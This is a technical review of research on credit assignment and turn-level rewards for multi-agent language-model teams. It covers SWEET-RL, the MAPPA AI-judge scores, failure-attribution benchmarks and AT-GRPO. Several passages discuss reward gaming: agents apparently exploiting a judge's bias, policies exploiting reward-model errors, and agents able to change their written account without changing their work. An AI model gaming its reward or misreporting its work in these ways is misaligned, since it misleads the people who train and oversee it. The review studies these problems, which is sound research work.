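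### How an answer key helps to judge a question

Suppose a client wants the coder's function to return nothing when it receives an empty list. A question about empty lists looks no more promising than one about variable names if the critic has only the conversation. The reference solution has a special line for empty lists, which the coder could not have guessed, so a critic with access to that solution can reward the question even if the coder later fails the job because of an unrelated mistake.

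Zhou and colleagues prove that a critic can use information the agent lacks without misleading a policy-gradient method on average. If the critic gives the true advantages for each possible solution, averaging them over the solutions that fit the conversation gives the ordinary advantage. An agent that guesses gets too much credit when the guess is right and too much blame when it is wrong, and these errors cancel on average.

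The proof does not cover the second stage of SWEET-RL, however, because DPO uses only the ranking of the candidates, not the gaps between their scores. Suppose half of clients want duplicates kept and half want them removed. A coder that guesses will be right, and succeed, half the time, while one that asks will succeed 90% of the time. But a critic that is given each client's wish will always rank the right guess first, asking second and the wrong guess last. Over many clients, asking ranks above each guess half the time and below it half the time, so the rankings don't favor asking. A policy gradient would train the coder to ask because it uses the sizes of the advantages.

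In practice, the SWEET-RL agents learned to ask more questions before answering, so this problem did not dominate. Probably most candidates early in a conversation were questions, and the critic mainly had to tell good ones from bad ones. But the example shows that a critic with privileged information can reward lucky guesses, and a trainer should check for this.

A critic that reads only transcripts has a more basic problem when the people or agents in them knew things that the transcripts leave out. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, proves that it may then be impossible to tell from the transcripts even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a developer asks about empty lists on half of all jobs, whenever the client's tone suggests it, and every job succeeds. The transcripts don't record the tone. Perhaps the jobs where the developer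 asked would have failed without the question, and asking would have done no harm on the others. Asking then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. Or perhaps the question made no difference where the developer asked it, but would have annoyed the other clients into cancelling. Asking then lowers the success rate by 50 points. The transcripts and results are identical in both cases, so no critic could learn from any number of them whether asking helps.

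This matters most when training critics on records of human professionals. On ColBench, the model that produced the conversations chose its messages from the recorded text alone, so it could not act on hidden clues. Zhang still advises treating a critic's scores as predictions unless someone has checked them by returning to the same situation and trying an alternative. The test in which the critic chose the messages is a partial check of this kind, since better choices led to more successes.

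### How far the ColBench results reach

ColBench's reward is delayed, but for these models it is not very sparse. If every task were equally hard, a success rate of 22.4% would mean that 87% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. Forming the critic's pairs requires such differences in outcome.

The 15,000 training conversations would include about 3,400 successes if the untrained model did as well on them as on the test tasks. A team that succeeds 0.5% of the time would produce about 75 from the same number of conversations. With 3,000 conversations, which would include perhaps 670 successes, SWEET-RL did no better than training without a critic. SWEET-RL therefore seems to speed up learning from a moderate number of successes, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to help a team that almost never succeeds.

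The simulated human is also an unusually easy client. It has the finished solution and its requirements do not change, whereas real clients often have to work out what they want. Its replies in the published transcripts are sometimes vague, though, and some break off mid-sentence. Someone also has to supply a reference solution for each training task. A company might use deliverables that its clients accepted in the past, but a critic that relies on one accepted design could penalize an equally good alternative.

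The hidden tests can be wrong too. In one task, the model must write a function that decides whether a government should recognize a tribe. The untrained 8B model wrote a function that rejects any tribe already recognized, and failed. The model trained with SWEET-RL asked more questions and learned that existing recognition is sufficient. Its function passed every test, so the conversation would have received full reward in training, even though the function leaves out the minimum ancestry ratio that the simulated human had repeatedly mentioned.

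Zhou and colleagues trained only on stored conversations because talking to real people is expensive. The policy therefore could not test new behavior on the simulated human during training and learn from the result. This choice also ruled out a comparison with methods such as PPO that generate new rollouts during training, so the 6-point gain is over other methods that learn from stored data.

Finally, only one agent learns in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. If the coder and the tester both learned, a critic trained on last week's conversations could undervalue tests that the coder has since learned to use. The experiments do not show how often a team would have to retrain the critic.

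### A preprint with the same names

A preprint posted in March 2026 also presents a method called SWEET-RL and a benchmark called ColBench. *SWEET-RL* (2026), which has not been through peer review, does not cite Zhou and colleagues and describes something different:

| | Zhou and colleagues | *SWEET-RL*, the 2026 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Over 10,000 programming tasks and over 10,000 web design tasks | 3,800 sessions in software and industrial design |
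| Length | Up to 10 rounds | 5 to 25 turns |
| Turn score | Trained critic that reads the reference solution | Change in a progress score, minus a communication cost |
| Reported gain | Success up from 34.4% to 40.4% | Success up "24.3%", with no absolute rates |

The preprint claims to address the sparse rewards that hold back collaborative AI in professional settings, and it reports 35.1% less error accumulation as well as the 24.3% gain. Neither number can be checked, because the text does not name the language model, explain how progress is calculated or give the size of the communication cost. It is also unclear whether 24.3% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. If the success rate started at 40%, a relative gain would raise it to about 50%, while a gain in percentage points would raise it to about 64%.

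Some of the preprint's citations are unrelated to the claims they are meant to support. For the problem of credit assignment, it cites a paper on reducing vibration in an electron beam imaging system. For the need for step-by-step feedback, it cites papers on waves overtopping coastal defences and on a "dung beetle optimizer". The error measure also gives early mistakes the least weight, although the preprint's stated concern is early mistakes that grow. It multiplies an error in turn $t$ of $T$ by $\gamma^{T-t}$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 turns, a mistake in the first turn counts for only 14% as much as one in the last. Until someone reproduces the results, neither figure should count as evidence that dense rewards help.

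The preprint's reward formula is still worth examining, because a trainer might well come up with it independently:

$$R_t = \Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t) - \eta C_t$$

The first two terms reward progress and the third penalizes communication, where $C_t$ is the penalty for the turn and $\eta$ is its weight. Without the third term, this would be potential-based shaping with no discount and no separate outcome reward. If $\Phi$ returned to zero at the end of the job, as the shaping theorem requires, the total rewards of different rollouts would differ only by the communication penalty. The final value of $\Phi$ must therefore reflect whether the job succeeded.

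Suppose the reward subtracts a penalty for each question, and $\Phi$ is the chance of success. A question that raises this chance by 0.05 but carries a penalty of 0.1 earns 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the agent learns not to ask it. The penalties do not cancel over the rollout as the progress terms do. If ten such questions would raise the chance of success from 30% to 80%, asking all of them adds 0.5 to the reward and subtracts 1. The agent therefore earns more by asking nothing and failing 70% of the time. If the penalty were 0.02 per question, it would ask all ten.

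A penalty for asking questions is reasonable if it reflects the value of the client's time relative to a finished job. Otherwise it changes what the agent learns, however accurate the progress score is. It can also do damage early in training, when the agent has not yet learned to use the client's answers. Asking gains the agent nothing at that stage, so even a small penalty teaches it to stop, and it then never gets the answers it would need to practise on.

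### Other ways to get turn scores from outcomes

*SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give each step a contribution, so that the contributions in a rollout add up to its final reward. Many splits meet this requirement. In a successful rollout of two steps, contributions of 0.9 and 0.1 fit just as well as 0.1 and 0.9, so the model again has to learn from patterns across many rollouts. The trainer then rewards each step for its contribution and adds a bonus if the environment could execute the action.

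They tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with a 3-billion-parameter model. Ordinary PPO succeeded on 73.9% of unseen tasks and the full method on 79.1%. The bonus for executable actions and the learned contributions each reached 77.6% on their own, although the bonus uses only information the environment already supplies and the contributions require a trained model. The percentages are consistent with ALFWorld's set of 134 unseen tasks, which would mean that adding the contributions to the bonus solved two more tasks.

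*T2SPO* (2026) uses an existing, frozen prediction model instead of training a new scorer. The model estimates each step's progress from past successful rollouts. The paper reports more successes than GRPO on ALFWorld and an online shopping benchmark. Like the SWEET-RL critic, the method needs some successes to start from.

A trainer may be able to extract turn scores from a policy that has already learned from outcomes. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* derives such scores for agents from the log-ratio of an action's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model. These scores are called implicit process rewards because nobody trains a separate model to produce them. The SWEET-RL critic has the same form. In an ablation on ColBench, it reached 40.4%, while a critic that produced explicit scores through a new output layer reached 36.2%. Both critics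 read the reference solution. The result supports the log-ratio form, but the scores still depend on the information used in training. If outcome training has mistakenly reinforced a useless message, the ratio will rate that message highly.

The partner's replies can also be used to score turns, without a reference solution. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a turn if the reply to it changes what the agent does next. It compares the probability of the agent's actual next message given the real reply with its probability when the reply is replaced by "No information found." This resembles the influence bonus in Dr. MAMR, but InfoPO credits the message that drew out the reply. The bonus counts most when all the rollouts in a group have the same outcome, in which case GRPO alone would learn nothing from them.

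On ColBench's programming tasks, 34.5% of groups were like this early in training with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Three existing reinforcement learning methods reached success rates of 34.2% to 36.1%, and InfoPO reached 43.9%. Training with the information bonus but no outcome reward reached only 28.5%, so the bonus worked better as a supplement than as the sole goal. These figures are not comparable with those for SWEET-RL, because Kong and colleagues used different models for both the agent and the simulated human, and trained on new conversations. But they show that a turn score computed without an answer key can help on this benchmark. The extra calculations made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

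An agent can also look back over a finished rollout and rate its own actions, which is easier than rating them at the time because it can see what happened next. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, had Llama-3-8B do this in a text game about cooking. The model rated each of its actions +1 or −1, and the trainer added the ratings to the game's own occasional rewards. Some runs replaced the ratings with random or reversed ones:

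| Ratings added to the game's rewards | Task completion on the test set |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5% |
| The model's own | 25.6% |
| The model's own, with calibration | 28.9% |
| Random | 19.0% |
| Reversed | 0.2% |

This is the most direct test of density in this group of experiments. Random ratings are as dense as real ones, but the agent performed worse with them than with the gaps left unfilled. The model's own uncalibrated ratings helped by about one point.

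Yao and colleagues found that the model overrated the command that lists what the player is carrying, rating it useful 81% of the time. After training on its own ratings, the model used the command for 24% of its actions, up from 9%. The calibration step rewards the model for keeping the share of actions it rates as useful close to the share of the game's points it earned. This cut the command to 14% of actions and raised the model's agreement with human ratings from 67% to 72%, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. Because calibration compares only totals, the model can still rate the wrong actions as useful even when it rates the right number that way.

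## AI judges that score every agent's actions

A trained critic learns from successful rollouts, so it helps little when a team almost never succeeds. An *AI judge* is a large language model that a trainer prompts to score agents' actions, such as writing a draft program or a batch of tests. It needs no further training, so it can score every turn from the first rollout on, even if the job fails, and each score goes to the agent that acted.

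Li, Ren and Yan (*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, 2026) trained teams of three agents on an AI judge's scores of each agent's actions. They call the method MAPPA and the judge a "coach". They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who developed CCPO. MAPPA's judge is much stronger than the small fixed one in the SWEET-RL experiments, which was easily swayed by length and format.

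### From a score to an update

In MAPPA, every agent starts as a copy of the same small open model, and each copy is trained separately. The judge, a larger model from Google's Gemini family, reads the agent's role, its input, what it wrote and the output of any tool it called, then scores the action from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues found that this scale worked better than decimals between 0 and 1, probably because ratings out of ten are common in the text that language models learn from. The judge sees the correct answer, or the measured quality of the team's predictions, only when it scores the last action of the last agent.

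The trainer rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The raw advantage of an action is the sum of the agent's own rewards from that action to its last:

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k$$

The trainer then subtracts the average over all agents and tasks in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. Like Zhao and colleagues, Li and colleagues avoid GRPO because rollouts of the same problem diverge after the first turn.

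Because no score is below zero, adding up the scores tends to reward extra actions. A modeler that finishes in one turn scored 9 receives 0.9, while one that takes five turns scored 4 each receives 2.0. In the data science experiment, limits of two to five turns per agent kept this incentive small but did not remove it.

Judging is fairly cheap. A training run on maths problems needed 3,000 to 10,000 calls to the judge, which Li and colleagues estimate cost $50 to $150.

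### The missing file

The data science team has a data engineer, a modeler and an analyst. The data engineer cleans the data and saves three files, one of which holds the test cases that need predictions. The modeler trains a prediction model and saves it. The analyst loads the model and the test cases and writes the team's predictions to a final file.

Suppose the data engineer fails to save the test cases. The modeler completes its task, but the analyst has nothing to make predictions for, and the grader reports that it found no predictions. An outcome reward would give all three agents zero. According to Li and colleagues, the MAPPA judge gives the low score to the data engineer and does not penalize an analyst that correctly reports the problem.

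The judge's prompt contains the rule for assigning blame. If the file of test cases is missing, the data engineer is at fault; if the model is missing, the modeler is; and if both exist, the fault probably lies in the analyst's code. This is a sensible way to use what a programmer already knows about a pipeline. But the judge can apply the rule by checking a list of file names, so this is weak evidence that a judge could trace a failure through a long conversation with a client.

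The scoring guide in the same prompt also partly conflicts with the rule. It allows a 6 or 7 for code that ran and saved most of its files, as the careless data engineer's did, and a 2 or 3 for code that crashed because of an upstream failure, as an analyst's would if it tried to load the missing file. Read literally, the guide could give the innocent analyst the lower score. The judge also scores each action separately, so blaming the data engineer while scoring the analyst doesn't lower the data engineer's score. The judge has to detect the omission again when it scores the data engineer's code. Li and colleagues publish four of the judge's evaluations, but none shows this case.

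On a stroke-prediction task, the data engineer created two new features after it had already listed the columns to keep, so the program dropped both. The code could run without an error message, and the loss would barely lower an outcome reward. The judge spotted the mistake and gave the action 0.6 (the published examples use a scale from 0 to 1).

In another example, an agent failed to solve a geometry problem but received a score of 0.8, largely because it had checked one of its assumptions against the diagram and corrected it. That is good reasoning, but the score is weak evidence that it helped the next agent reach the answer.

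### What the experiments compared

The maths team had a problem solver, a code executor and a verifier that gave the final answer. Li and colleagues trained it on 512 problems from AIME, an American school competition, and tested it on 30 newer AIME problems and 32 from the slightly easier AMC. The team attempted each test problem four times.

| Model | AIME, untrained | AIME, best | AMC, untrained | AMC, best |
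|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 66.7% | 78.1% | 85.9% |

"Best" means the best checkpoint on that benchmark, from a single training run tested every four steps. The 5.0-point gain on AIME is six more correct answers in 120 attempts, which could easily come from picking the luckiest of about 26 checkpoints. Luck is much less likely to explain the 17.5-point gain, which is 21 more correct answers, or the smaller model's 17.2-point gain on AMC. In another run, where each agent saw only the previous agent's output, the larger model gained 5.8 points on AIME and 3.9 on AMC.

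Some of the improvement may have come from agents learning to finish within their output limit rather than getting better at mathematics. Finishing in time improves an agent's score under almost any reward. Each agent's output stopped after 4,000 tokens, including its private reasoning, and the judge's prompt included an instruction to consider whether the agent had stayed within the limit. During training, the larger model's answers became shorter and its code executor ran code more often.

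For the data science experiment, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B team on 64 tasks in the style of the competition site Kaggle and held out six. Four of the six were classification tasks, where the team predicts a category, and two were regression tasks, where it predicts a number. The success rate, which evidently counts runs that produced usable predictions, rose from 50.0% (12 of 24 attempts) to 66.7% (16 of 24) at the best checkpoint.

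This gain is small enough to be luck. If the team had learned nothing and every attempt had a 50% chance of success, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one of the 42 later checkpoints would reach 66.7%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers that probability, but the success rate alone is not enough to conclude that training helped here.

The paper's headline improvement in quality, "up to 47%", comes mostly from the same few attempts. It is the reduction in average error on regression tasks, where each failed attempt counts as an error of 50%. Two more of the eight regression attempts succeeded, which lowered the average from 23.2% to 12.3%. Among successful attempts, the error fell from 7.1% to 6.9%.

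Neither experiment includes a team trained on the final result alone. Both compare trained teams with untrained ones, so the larger maths gains are good evidence that training helped, but they don't show that scoring every action helped. Li and colleagues claim that dense scores dramatically improve sample efficiency over outcome rewards, but they ran no experiment that tests this. A simple test would have been to train the same agents on the same number of rollouts, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer.

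An outcome reward might well have worked, because it would not have been sparse. Even at the lowest starting success rate, 24.2% on AIME, 89% of groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures if all the problems were equally hard. Li and colleagues say the judge allows learning even when every attempt fails. That would be its most valuable use, but these teams succeeded too often to test it.

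The judge has the result when it scores the last agent, so its scores also contain outcome information. In the data science team, the last agent, the analyst, had the largest rise in average score, from 5.56 to 7.24 at the best checkpoint, while the data engineer's score fell from 5.43 to 5.09. Better files from the other agents may partly explain the analyst's rise, but the scores don't show that every agent learned its own part.

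### The drift towards regression

Li and colleagues continued training the data science team past its best checkpoint, which came after 11 passes through the training tasks. By pass 21, the judge's average scores on regression and classification tasks had diverged. The last three rows of the table give the regression average minus the classification average.

| | Untrained | Pass 11 | Pass 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
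| Classification success | 43.8% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Regression success | 62.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Score gap, data engineer | +1.15 | +1.40 | +1.67 |
| Score gap, modeler | +0.51 | +1.06 | +1.02 |
| Score gap, analyst | +1.80 | +1.17 | +0.77 |

Regression predictions also kept getting more accurate. Between passes 11 and 21, their root-mean-square error in successful runs fell from 9.5% to 8.0% of the range. The judge had favored regression tasks throughout, and Li and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to exploit this preference, though they did not test this hypothesis.

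The hypothesis is incomplete because an agent cannot choose which task it gets. If the judge added one point to every score on regression tasks, the bonus would act only as a baseline. A bias steers an agent only if it depends on the agent's actions. All the tasks train the same weights, so a habit could spread if it gained two points on regression tasks and lost one on equally common classification tasks. The average gaps in the table are not enough to determine whether this happened.

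The gaps may not be a bias. The untrained team already succeeded more often on regression, so a fair judge would have given it higher scores there. The prompt also contributed by capping the analyst's score based on the quality of the predictions. On regression tasks, an analyst could get a 9 if the error was below 10% of the range, and untrained successful runs already averaged 9.8%. That standard can be easy to meet. For example, if a few mansions stretch the range of house prices, a model that predicts the average price for every house might meet it. On classification tasks, a 9 required a ROC-AUC of 0.85, where random guessing scores 0.5.

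The decline in classification could also be due to chance, since successes fell from nine to seven out of 16. To test whether the gap in the judge's average scores caused it, a trainer could subtract the average for each type of task from the scores on that type and train the team again. If classification still declined, the gap would not be the cause.

### Whether a judge can find the faulty step

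MAPPA's claim to assign credit holds only if its judge can tell which agent caused a problem. Researchers study this ability separately as *failure attribution*, in which a model reads the record of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. The first failure attribution benchmark for agent teams, Who&When, appeared in 2025 with 184 failed runs that experts had labelled. Some of the runs come from automatically assembled teams and the rest from a hand-designed team.

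Early results were poor. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports original step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts, and *AgenTracer* reports that the reasoning models of its time generally scored below 10%. Newer models do better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with plain step-by-step prompting and with a graph of how the steps influence one another.

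In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the TraceElephant benchmark from 220 failures. Its records include what each agent read as well as what it wrote. The main method they tested is an agent that searches the record for the cause of the failure. One version can also rerun the team from a suspected step.

| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
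| Who&When, automatic teams: Opus 5, step by step | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| Who&When, automatic teams: Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built team: Opus 5, step by step | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Who&When, hand-built team: Opus 5, influence graph | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| TraceElephant: full record | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| TraceElephant: full record and correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant: the same, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

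Judges identify the right agent much more often than the right step, partly because a team has fewer agents than steps. Hiding the agents' inputs and the system description cut one method's step accuracy on TraceElephant from 30% to 17%, even when it had the correct answer. This result supports giving the judge each agent's input and tool output, as MAPPA does.

A label also depends on the rule for assigning blame. In TraceElephant, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier assigned to catch such errors misses it, the verifier gets the blame, because the team could still have recovered until then. But a reward should reflect both mistakes, since both agents need to learn from the failure. Suppose a coder and a tester have a 90% chance of success when the coder's draft has no bugs. The tester catches two thirds of the coder's bugs, and any bug it misses ruins the job. Writing a bug then lowers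 the chance of success from 90% to 60%, and missing it lowers the chance from 60% to zero. A judge that follows TraceElephant's rule would penalize only the tester.

### Errors that researchers plant

Experts' labels are opinions about what caused a failure. *Who&When Pro* (2026) instead replays a successful run up to a chosen step, inserts an error there and lets the run continue. It contains 12,326 failures made this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only errors that turn a success into a failure, so each failure has a known cause.

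However, planted errors can leave traces that give them away. Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the planted error in 56% to 59% of the runs. A simple word-counting classifier found it every time, even though it looked at each step alone. The agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error in all but one run, an unintended result of how the researchers had inserted the error.

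Judges trained on these labels learned to rely on an accidental pattern in them. Xu and Gao fine-tuned small models that scored at least 99.7%, but the scores fell by 31 to 99 points when they added plausible reasoning after the error. The untrained judges lost at most 9 points. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum, and some of that apparent success might come from similar traces. A trained judge can still be useful. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on replayed and planted failures, and the model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When.

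The untrained judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning, the judges' accuracy fell to between 11% and 15%. This reliance is a weakness because an agent in training can change its account without changing the work.

In the Aegis benchmark, a judge has to name every faulty agent in a conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on a measure that gives partial credit, while blaming every agent scored 49.2%. A team reward also penalizes every agent after a failure, so the judge was hardly an improvement by this measure. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with only 1.5% for blaming every agent. Exact matches matter more for assigning credit, because each agent wrongly blamed gets a wrong penalty.

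### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that judges look worse than they are because benchmarks accept only one cause for each failure. For the study, three experts marked every step they considered faulty in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. For example, one expert might think that the agents should have searched the web first, while another might accept their decision to write code.

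The researchers then asked each language model three times to mark faulty steps, and ranked the steps by number of votes. They compared this ranking with the experts' on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs of a hand-built team and 0.79 on runs of automatically assembled teams. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different companies raised the scores to up to 0.50 and 0.82.

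This is good evidence that judges can partly identify where runs go wrong. It doesn't establish the same researchers' conclusion that earlier low scores came from the benchmarks rather than the models. Even where researchers had planted the error themselves, so the cause was known, Xu and Gao's judges missed it in more than 40% of runs. Some of those answers may have named another real mistake, which Xu and Gao's scoring counts as wrong. Either way, a trainer could set each step's penalty to the share of votes against it, so that the agent loses less reward for a disputed step than for an obvious mistake.

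### What wrong blame does to training

If a judge's mistakes are random, they average out over many rollouts. Suppose a failed run has ten steps, and a judge finds the faulty one 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The faulty step still gets blamed almost four times as often as any other. A second judge with the same accuracy might blame the last step whenever it is wrong. That step would then get 70% of the blame however many rollouts the trainer runs, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes will average out.

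MAPPA's judge also has an easier task than the one in the benchmarks. It scores each action separately instead of identifying the one step that caused a failure, and its teams took perhaps three to nine actions on a maths problem. The hand-built team's runs collected by In, Kim and colleagues averaged 33 steps. The low step accuracies therefore do not mean that MAPPA's scores were mostly wrong, but long professional projects are more like the benchmarks than like a pipeline with a checklist of files.

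A judge that can investigate may be more reliable than one that only reads. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which runs code and tests to find out whether an agent failed a software task because it made a mistake or because the task was defective. Its best version, which used GPT-5.2 Codex, agreed with human labels almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another. A defective task can make every action in a good rollout look like a mistake, so a trainer would want to check for defects before asking a judge which agent to blame.

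## How well outcome-only training does

The best argument for training on outcomes alone is that a final reward is harder to game than an opinion about each step. A hidden test suite runs the finished program, so an agent can't sway it by describing its work well, as it could with an AI judge. A final reward is also closer to what the client wants, and it leaves agents free to find methods that no judge would have thought to reward. If learning from outcomes is slow, the trainer may be able to speed it up by sampling and comparing attempts more cleverly.

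DeepSeek's developers used outcome-only training for R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and gave three reasons for dropping process reward models. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit a trained reward model's errors, so the developers would have to keep retraining the reward model. These reasons come from work on single models. In a team, defining steps is less of a problem because each turn is a natural step, but checking them is more of one because judges often blame the wrong step in a long run.

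### Comparing actions that share a history

Zhao and colleagues train teams with a method called AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO). At each agent's turn, the trainer compares four candidate actions for the same prompt, using their team and local rewards, and continues the job from the best one. The policy trains on all four candidates. A 15-turn job requires generating 60 turns, compared with 480 if the trainer continued every candidate to the end of the job.

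Two rollouts of the same problem illustrate AT-GRPO's advantage over ordinary grouping. In one, the coder's draft is nearly right, the team has an 80% chance of success, and the tester adds a useless test. In the other, the draft is poor, and an excellent test raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%. If the trainer compares the final results, the useless test comes out ahead 56% of the time and the excellent one only 6%. AT-GRPO instead compares the excellent test with three other tests of the same poor draft.

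Ordinary grouping mainly makes the estimated advantages noisy, although Zhao and colleagues say it biases them. Useful and useless tests both follow good drafts in some rollouts and bad drafts in others, so the errors cancel over many rollouts, apart from a small effect of dividing by the standard deviation. But noise can still ruin a short run, and these runs lasted only 150 updates.

The table gives success rates for teams built on the 8-billion-parameter model. In the last column, both agents share one set of weights.

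| Task | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 72.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Sokoban | 16.0% | 30.0% | 96.0% |
| Plan-Path | 71.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| CodeContests | 17.6% | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.0% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.6% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Ordinary GRPO improved the team's results on all three puzzles but worsened them on all six code and maths benchmarks, three of which are not in the table. The CodeContests percentages fit a test set of 165 problems. If that is its size, the team solved 29 before training, 17 after ordinary GRPO and 30 after AT-GRPO. AT-GRPO's better comparisons prevented the decline, but the team solved only one more problem than before training.

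Diverging histories probably don't fully explain the damage. A team built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model also had them, yet ordinary GRPO slightly improved its scores on all three code benchmarks. AT-GRPO both makes fairer comparisons and searches for a good next move, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

The search relies on the strong assumption that an action with a higher immediate reward is never worse in the long run. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto goals, and the team reward is the share of boxes on their goals. Sometimes the player has to push one box off its goal to let another past. A turn that ends with the box off its goal gets a lower reward, so the trainer discourages it and continues from another candidate, even if the puzzle has no other solution.

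### Dense and outcome-only rewards on three puzzles

Zhao and colleagues also tested directly whether AT-GRPO needs dense rewards. They used 4 × 4 Sudoku, 6 × 6 Sokoban and Plan-Path, in which the team must find a route around obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. One agent writes a program to compute a solution, and the other checks the output and decides what to do.

The dense rewards gave the agents a lot of help. In Plan-Path, the team reward was the reduction in distance to the goal, and most of the planner's local reward depended on whether its move lay on a shortest path, so computing the reward required the solution. In Sokoban, most of the planner's local reward came from avoiding positions where a box gets stuck. The outcome-only version replaced these with a team reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise, plus a local reward for a correctly formatted action.

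| Puzzle | Before training | Outcome-only | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Sudoku | 72.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Plan-Path | 71.0% | 89.0% | 93.0% |

(The first column comes from the paper's main results. The appendix that reports this test appears to have swapped the Sokoban and Sudoku figures.)

The dense rewards added at most 4 points. The scores are consistent with a test set of 200 puzzles. If that was the size, a difference of 3 or 4 points has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so these gains could be chance. Training the agents together rather than separately made a much larger difference, raising their success rate as a team from 16% to 96% in a separate test on Plan-Path with the smaller model.

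This is good evidence that training can work without guidance on the intermediate steps. It is much weaker evidence about sparse rewards, because the outcome-only reward was not sparse. If every puzzle were equally hard, even the untrained team would get both successes and failures in about half of its groups of four attempts at Sokoban, and in nearly three quarters of its groups on the other two puzzles. In Sudoku, the "dense" team reward was also 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise, so the two versions differed only in their local rewards.

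The outcome-only reward may not have been delayed either. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a single result that the trainer copies to every turn. If all four candidates at a turn received the same copy, subtracting their average would cancel it, and the team could learn only to format its actions. That could hardly have raised Sokoban from 16% to 93%. The trainer probably checked whether each candidate solved the puzzle, which is possible because an agent can submit a whole path or a completed grid in one turn. Zhao and colleagues also refer to a verifiable reward for each action when they justify the method. If so, the experiment removed partial credit but still scored every turn immediately.

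A trainer could do the same for a coder by running the hidden tests on each candidate draft. But a tester's message or a question to a client cannot pass those tests, so all four candidates would score zero and the trainer would have no basis for choosing among them. The proof that continuing from the best candidate is optimal treats tied candidates as equally good, although the stated assumption covers only candidates with different scores. With pass/fail rewards on a long job, nearly all candidates would tie.

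Zhao and colleagues' outcome-only team beat a single agent trained with GRPO, which reached 47% on Plan-Path, by 42 points. They also say the team beat a single agent by 77 points under identical reward conditions, but that agent was untrained and received no rewards. They add that dense rewards speed up learning, which is plausible, but they give only the final scores for this comparison.

### When totals are almost as good as step rewards

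Theory can separate the value of the information in a reward from the quality of a particular algorithm. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied how much a trainer loses by seeing only the total reward of each stored rollout. Their method chooses the model of step rewards, $\hat r$, that best reproduces the totals $R$, by minimizing

$$\sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

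where $\tau$ is a stored rollout. The trainer then uses these estimates as if they were real step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in a policy's predicted average reward is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rollouts, $H$ the number of turns, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward models considered. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often this policy takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data did.

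Surprisingly, $C$ depends on single actions rather than whole rollouts. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 15 good choices. It is then $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times as likely to make all of them. Under a simpler analysis, the number of rollouts needed would grow with this ratio. By contrast, $C$ is only 2 if earlier choices don't affect which states come up later.

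Matching every rollout's total limits how a model of step rewards can misjudge individual turns. Suppose a team can reach the same draft in two ways and continue from it in two ways. If the model overrates one opening by 0.3, it has to underrate both continuations by 0.3 to get the totals right. It then has to overrate the other opening by 0.3 too, or it will be wrong about every rollout that begins with that opening. If it does, the errors cancel in every rollout and do no harm.

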